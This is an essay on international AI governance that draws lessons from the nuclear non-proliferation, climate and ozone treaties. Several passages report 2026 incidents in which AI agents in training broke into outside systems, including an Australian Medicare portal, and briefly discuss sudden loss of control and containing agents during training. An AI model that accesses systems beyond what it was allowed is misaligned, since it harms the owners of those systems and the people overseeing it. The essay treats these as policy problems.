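Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civil and dangerous uses. Inspectors can manage this because they can measure how enriched uranium is. Power stations mostly run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a weapon usually needs about 90 percent. Nobody has found a comparable scale for AI, where the same model may write a hospital's software and break into a foreign server. Compute is the best available substitute, but it is crude and would block some harmless models and let through some harmful ones. The draft allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, and regulators could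 add tests of specific abilities as those tests improve.

NPT inspectors also look for governments that have secretly decided to make a weapon. The AI incidents of 2026 involved no such decision. OpenAI did not intend to enter the Medicare portal, and an inspector checking for forbidden training might have found nothing wrong in its records.

For accidents of this sort, Chernobyl is a better precedent than the NPT. When the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, Moscow told nobody abroad until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. By the end of October, a convention was in force that requires states to warn others immediately of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross a border. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. The convention doesn't limit anyone's reactors, which helps explain why governments agreed so fast. A similar convention for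 AI would have required the American government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as it knew, and it would first have had to make OpenAI report the breach. The weakness is that an AI accident may be harder for other countries to detect than Chernobyl was for Sweden, since nobody in Australia noticed the agent.

### Who would gain from holding back

The consultants of 1946 admitted that their plan would speed up the end of the American nuclear monopoly, and an AI treaty would also require countries to give up advantages. Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones. Under a freeze, the United States would lose that lead and the profits that go with it, and China would lose its chance to overtake. Also, once a state can be sure of retaliating after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI, so each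 side may keep wanting more.

Supporters of a treaty reply that this leaves out the danger. If superintelligence would kill everyone, both countries gain far more from stopping than they lose, as in the assurance game, where each side will hold back if it trusts the other to. This reasoning is sound for a government that believes in the danger. But President Trump and President Xi have seen some break-ins, which are weaker evidence of danger than the photographs of two ruined cities that governments had seen by 1946. Trump has also said that he will not allow international regulation of AI.

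On this last point, the NPT is a poor match for a treaty that would restrain the United States and China. It lasted because the strongest states kept their nuclear weapons and stopped others from getting them. Washington and Beijing might well sign a similar AI treaty that kept frontier training out of third countries. That would reduce the number of future developers but place no limits on the American companies whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026.

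## The climate and ozone precedents

States build nuclear weapons deliberately, but damage to the climate and the ozone layer is an unintended result of ordinary business, mostly by private companies. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems arose the same way. The environmental treaties also call for self-restraint by the strongest states, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly does not. Governments began work on the two environmental problems within a few years of each other and used similar legal tools. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, but greenhouse gas emissions are still near their record high.

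### From binding targets to pledges

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, like other framework conventions, leaves binding detail to later agreements called protocols. Its parties agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, report their emissions and meet regularly, but no country had to cut its emissions by a set amount. The United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

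Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to bring their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement, so President Clinton never asked it to approve the protocol, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada joined but was soon on course to miss its target by a wide margin. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving the protocol in December 2012.

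The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets as a group, some by buying credits from others. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of which happened before countries negotiated the protocol. Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, largely in countries without targets.

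The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for falling short. The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 climate opinion, however, that a pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition. Nearly every country joined the agreement. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted their latest pledges, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from that month's climate summit in Türkiye. Many were late. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that fewer than a third of parties had submitted theirs by the end of September 2025.

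The draft decision credits the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, in some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their plans. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme's 2026 assessment projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Countries' pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but the path closest to the 1.5°C goal requires a 45 percent cut by then. Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies.

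Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the Paris Agreement caused. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than the UN expected in 2015, and countries would have bought cheap panels even without a treaty. But national climate policies do cut emissions, and having to publish a plan probably led some governments to adopt one.

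### Where the United States stands

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. On 7 January, President Trump had ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and treaties in the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*. The list includes the 1992 climate convention, the UN's climate science panel and the International Law Commission, whose articles on transboundary harm would support an Australian claim over AI. It does not include the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty.

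The United States is still a party to the climate convention but is due to leave on 27 February 2027, a year after it gave notice, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026). The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, according to Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), and legal experts are unsure whether a president can leave it on his own.

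According to the president of the previous year's summit, quoted in Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026), no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by 12 November. Switzerland's climate ambassador says the agreement still covers almost 90 percent of global emissions (Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump’s climate rollback could affect the world*). The American withdrawal still matters, however. In 2025 the UN expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. The 2026 forecast was worse, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes partly to the withdrawal.

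An AI treaty could not absorb the same loss. Three quarters of the computing capacity in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so a treaty without US participation would cover at most a quarter of that capacity.

### How the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 asked governments to do little more than share research. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed its parties to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The parties later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

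Every member of the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer should recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The protocol used trade restrictions to penalize states that did not join, known as non-parties. Parties could not buy CFCs from non-parties and later could not sell to them. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. States that could show they were obeying the protocol's limits anyway were exempt. Each new member shrank the market left to non-parties, so the restrictions hurt them more as membership grew. South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production, joined in 1992, partly to protect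 its exports.

China and India argued that rich countries had caused ozone depletion and should pay to solve it. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries can bind every party, without new ratification. Parties to the climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so their important decisions need consensus.

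The Montreal Protocol worked on governments that had strong reasons of their own to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, it would have gained about $1.3 trillion, after costs. For the Kyoto Protocol, Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an estimate of $12 billion in American benefits and $325 billion in costs. Economists' estimates of climate damage have risen a good deal since, but a government that believed the earlier figures had a selfish reason to sign the ozone treaty and refuse the climate one.

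The ozone treaty still has problems. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The parties have yet to explain a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. When they met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on new measures against illegal trade. They set the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical advisers had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*).

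### Making free-riders pay

The Paris Agreement includes no trade restrictions, and critics say its pledges invite free-riding because each country can promise roughly what it would have done anyway.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries form a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no effective club lasted, and the average carbon price settled at roughly a tenth of the level that would have been best for the world. With a target price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. With a target of $100, even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain a large club, because joining cost many regions more than the tariff did.

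Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs. Neither assumption looks safe. India and China have objected even to the European Union's carbon border charge, which covers only the carbon emitted in making a few kinds of goods, such as steel and cement.

A club of countries worried about AI would face the same limit. Duties such as reporting accidents and keeping unreleased agents off the open internet demand little, like the $25 carbon price, so a modest penalty might be enough to persuade a developer's home state to join. Halting frontier training would demand much more, as the $100 price does. The club could also offer members a benefit that outsiders want, such as early warning of security flaws found by members' AI models. The US government would find it harder to call this an attack on American business than it would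 a tariff.

### The climate panel and its imitators

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up in 1988 by the UN's weather and environment agencies, gives governments a common account of the science to negotiate from. It does no research of its own; unpaid authors assess published research. Governments and scientific organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by governments chooses the authors. Drafts go to other experts and then to governments for comment. For the first volume of the latest assessment, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

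Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting that can last two weeks. Scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report. Governments can still weaken the summary by removing material, as they did in 2014 with charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. But approval also makes the findings hard for governments to disown, because even those that depend on oil revenue have agreed to every sentence.

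An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to eight years. The sixth ran from 2015 to 2023, and the seventh is due to end in 2029. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that uncertainty about the timing of the next assessment could complicate the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

France and Canada proposed a similar panel for AI in 2018, but when it started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, it ran projects instead of assessing evidence. In an October 2023 *Financial Times* article, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted a standing group of independent experts to regularly tell governments what AI could do and what risks it posed, without recommending policy.

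The IPCC's seven-year assessment cycle is too slow for AI. The current cycle began four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and several generations of models have replaced GPT-4 since. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by about two thirds a year, it will fall by a factor of more than 2,000 over a full cycle.

The existing AI panels have therefore dropped line-by-line approval. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers final say over the text and has short updates between editions. The UN's AI panel released its first findings less than five months after the General Assembly approved its members. This faster process also makes the result easier for a government to ignore. When the United States declined to back the second AI Safety Report, it did not have to name a sentence it disputed. It has also ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC,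 so line-by-line approval does not keep a government involved either if it is determined to leave.

### A framework convention for AI

Researchers had been discussing a framework convention on AI for some time before Singapore called for one. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued for one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Under their proposal, governments would first agree on objectives, principles and a procedure for making protocols, then use the protocols to deal with particular risks.

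The first treaty might require parties to report serious AI accidents, name an official whom other governments can call, contribute to a shared scientific assessment and meet every year. Protocols could later add measures that governments would refuse today, such as standards for containing agents during training, limits on compute, inspections and compensation. A state that objected to a protocol could stay out of it without leaving the first treaty.

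Supporters think a weak treaty can grow stronger because a government that would never agree to limit AI training may still agree to report accidents. Once it has joined, its officials meet their counterparts regularly, and a permanent staff can prepare a protocol before a disaster makes politicians want one. For example, governments already had the Vienna Convention and a plan for further talks when the ozone hole made the news, and they finished the Montreal Protocol in two and a half years.

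The climate convention had all these advantages too, and emissions are still near their record 34 years later, so the framework design cannot explain why the ozone treaty succeeded. The design let governments act quickly once the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals wanted to, and the climate convention has never had the same degree of support from the largest emitters. A weak AI convention could also do some harm if governments cited it as a reason not to pass domestic laws.

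Anyone drafting an AI convention should at least copy the ozone treaty's rule that lets parties tighten limits by majority vote. Governments would agree to this most easily at the start, before any of them knows which later votes it will lose. The United States and China might still insist on a veto, in which case the other parties would learn early how far the convention was likely to grow.

### How AI compares

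The table applies the five points used for the nuclear precedent to all three problems.

| | Climate | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Billions of people and almost every company | A small number of chemical producers | About eight large developers, in two countries, and some smaller ones |
| What outsiders can see | Fuel use, forests and gases in the air | Gases in the air | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
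| What is scarce | Nothing easy to control, as fossil fuels are plentiful | Chemicals that need specialised plants | Advanced chips, for now |
| How harm arises | Gradually, through ordinary use | Gradually, through ordinary use | By accident, misuse or loss of control, perhaps suddenly |
| Who gains from restraint | Everyone in the long run, but those who cut pay first | Even a large producer acting alone | It depends on how likely a government thinks a disaster is |

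AI is much easier to regulate than greenhouse gas emissions because it has few developers. A climate treaty has to change how people heat their homes and travel to work, while an AI treaty could begin with the companies that train the largest models. The American and Chinese governments could settle most of the matter between them. Poorer countries would not have to give up a source of energy they depend on, though they would want assured access to AI that is already in use.

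On the other hand, a climate treaty can do a lot of good even if some countries don't join. If countries with 90 percent of emissions cut them by half, the world gets most of the benefit of a universal cut. But if a single developer outside an AI treaty could cause a catastrophe, the restraint of all the others might do little to prevent it. Full participation matters less for break-ins like the Medicare one, where partial compliance still helps.

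Gradual harm also leaves time to correct mistakes. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the UN assessment that Mail & Guardian summarises. That is serious, but governments can see it coming and strengthen their next pledges. A sudden loss of control over an AI system might leave no time for correction. A smaller accident could speed up an agreement, as the ozone hole did, but the break-ins of 2026 have so far produced mostly declarations.

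Verification is also harder for AI. Gases mix in the air, so monitoring stations far from China could detect emissions that nobody had reported. No instrument can detect a dangerous training run in that way. Military rivalry adds to the difficulty because countries may see leadership in AI as a military advantage, which they never did with refrigeration.

### Looking for a substitute

Ozone is the closer match, because only a few companies made CFCs, which needed special factories. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. But the treaty also depended on substitutes. In 1986 DuPont said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. People who bought refrigerators did not care which chemical was used to keep their food cold.

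Customers buy frontier AI for the same abilities that make it dangerous. For some purposes they could instead use specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed a broader substitute called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions. It might replace frontier models in much scientific research, if someone can build it. But it would not do office work unsupervised, which is a large part of what companies hope to buy. A customer could also connect it to a program that acted on its answers.

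A reliable method of controlling frontier models, which nobody has yet, would be the best substitute because customers could keep the product. The company that invented it would also have a commercial reason to support a treaty requiring everyone to use it. The ozone treaty shows why a substitute needs testing. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to cut HFCs by 80 percent by 2047.

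To prevent accidents during training, developers need to replace a practice rather than a product. An agent learning to research medical spending, for example, can practise on a copy of a government website with no internet connection instead of visiting the real one. Copies cost money and are less realistic, and the attack on Hugging Face made clear that developers would need better isolation too. But customers would get almost the same model, and the cost would be small compared with that of the training itself. An agreement on containment is therefore the part of AI governance that most resembles the Montreal Protocol.

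American chemical companies fought limits on CFCs for years. In 1986 they stopped opposing an international agreement, partly because they expected Congress to restrict CFCs anyway and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. If Congress or California required containment, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a similar reason to want Chinese developers to accept it.
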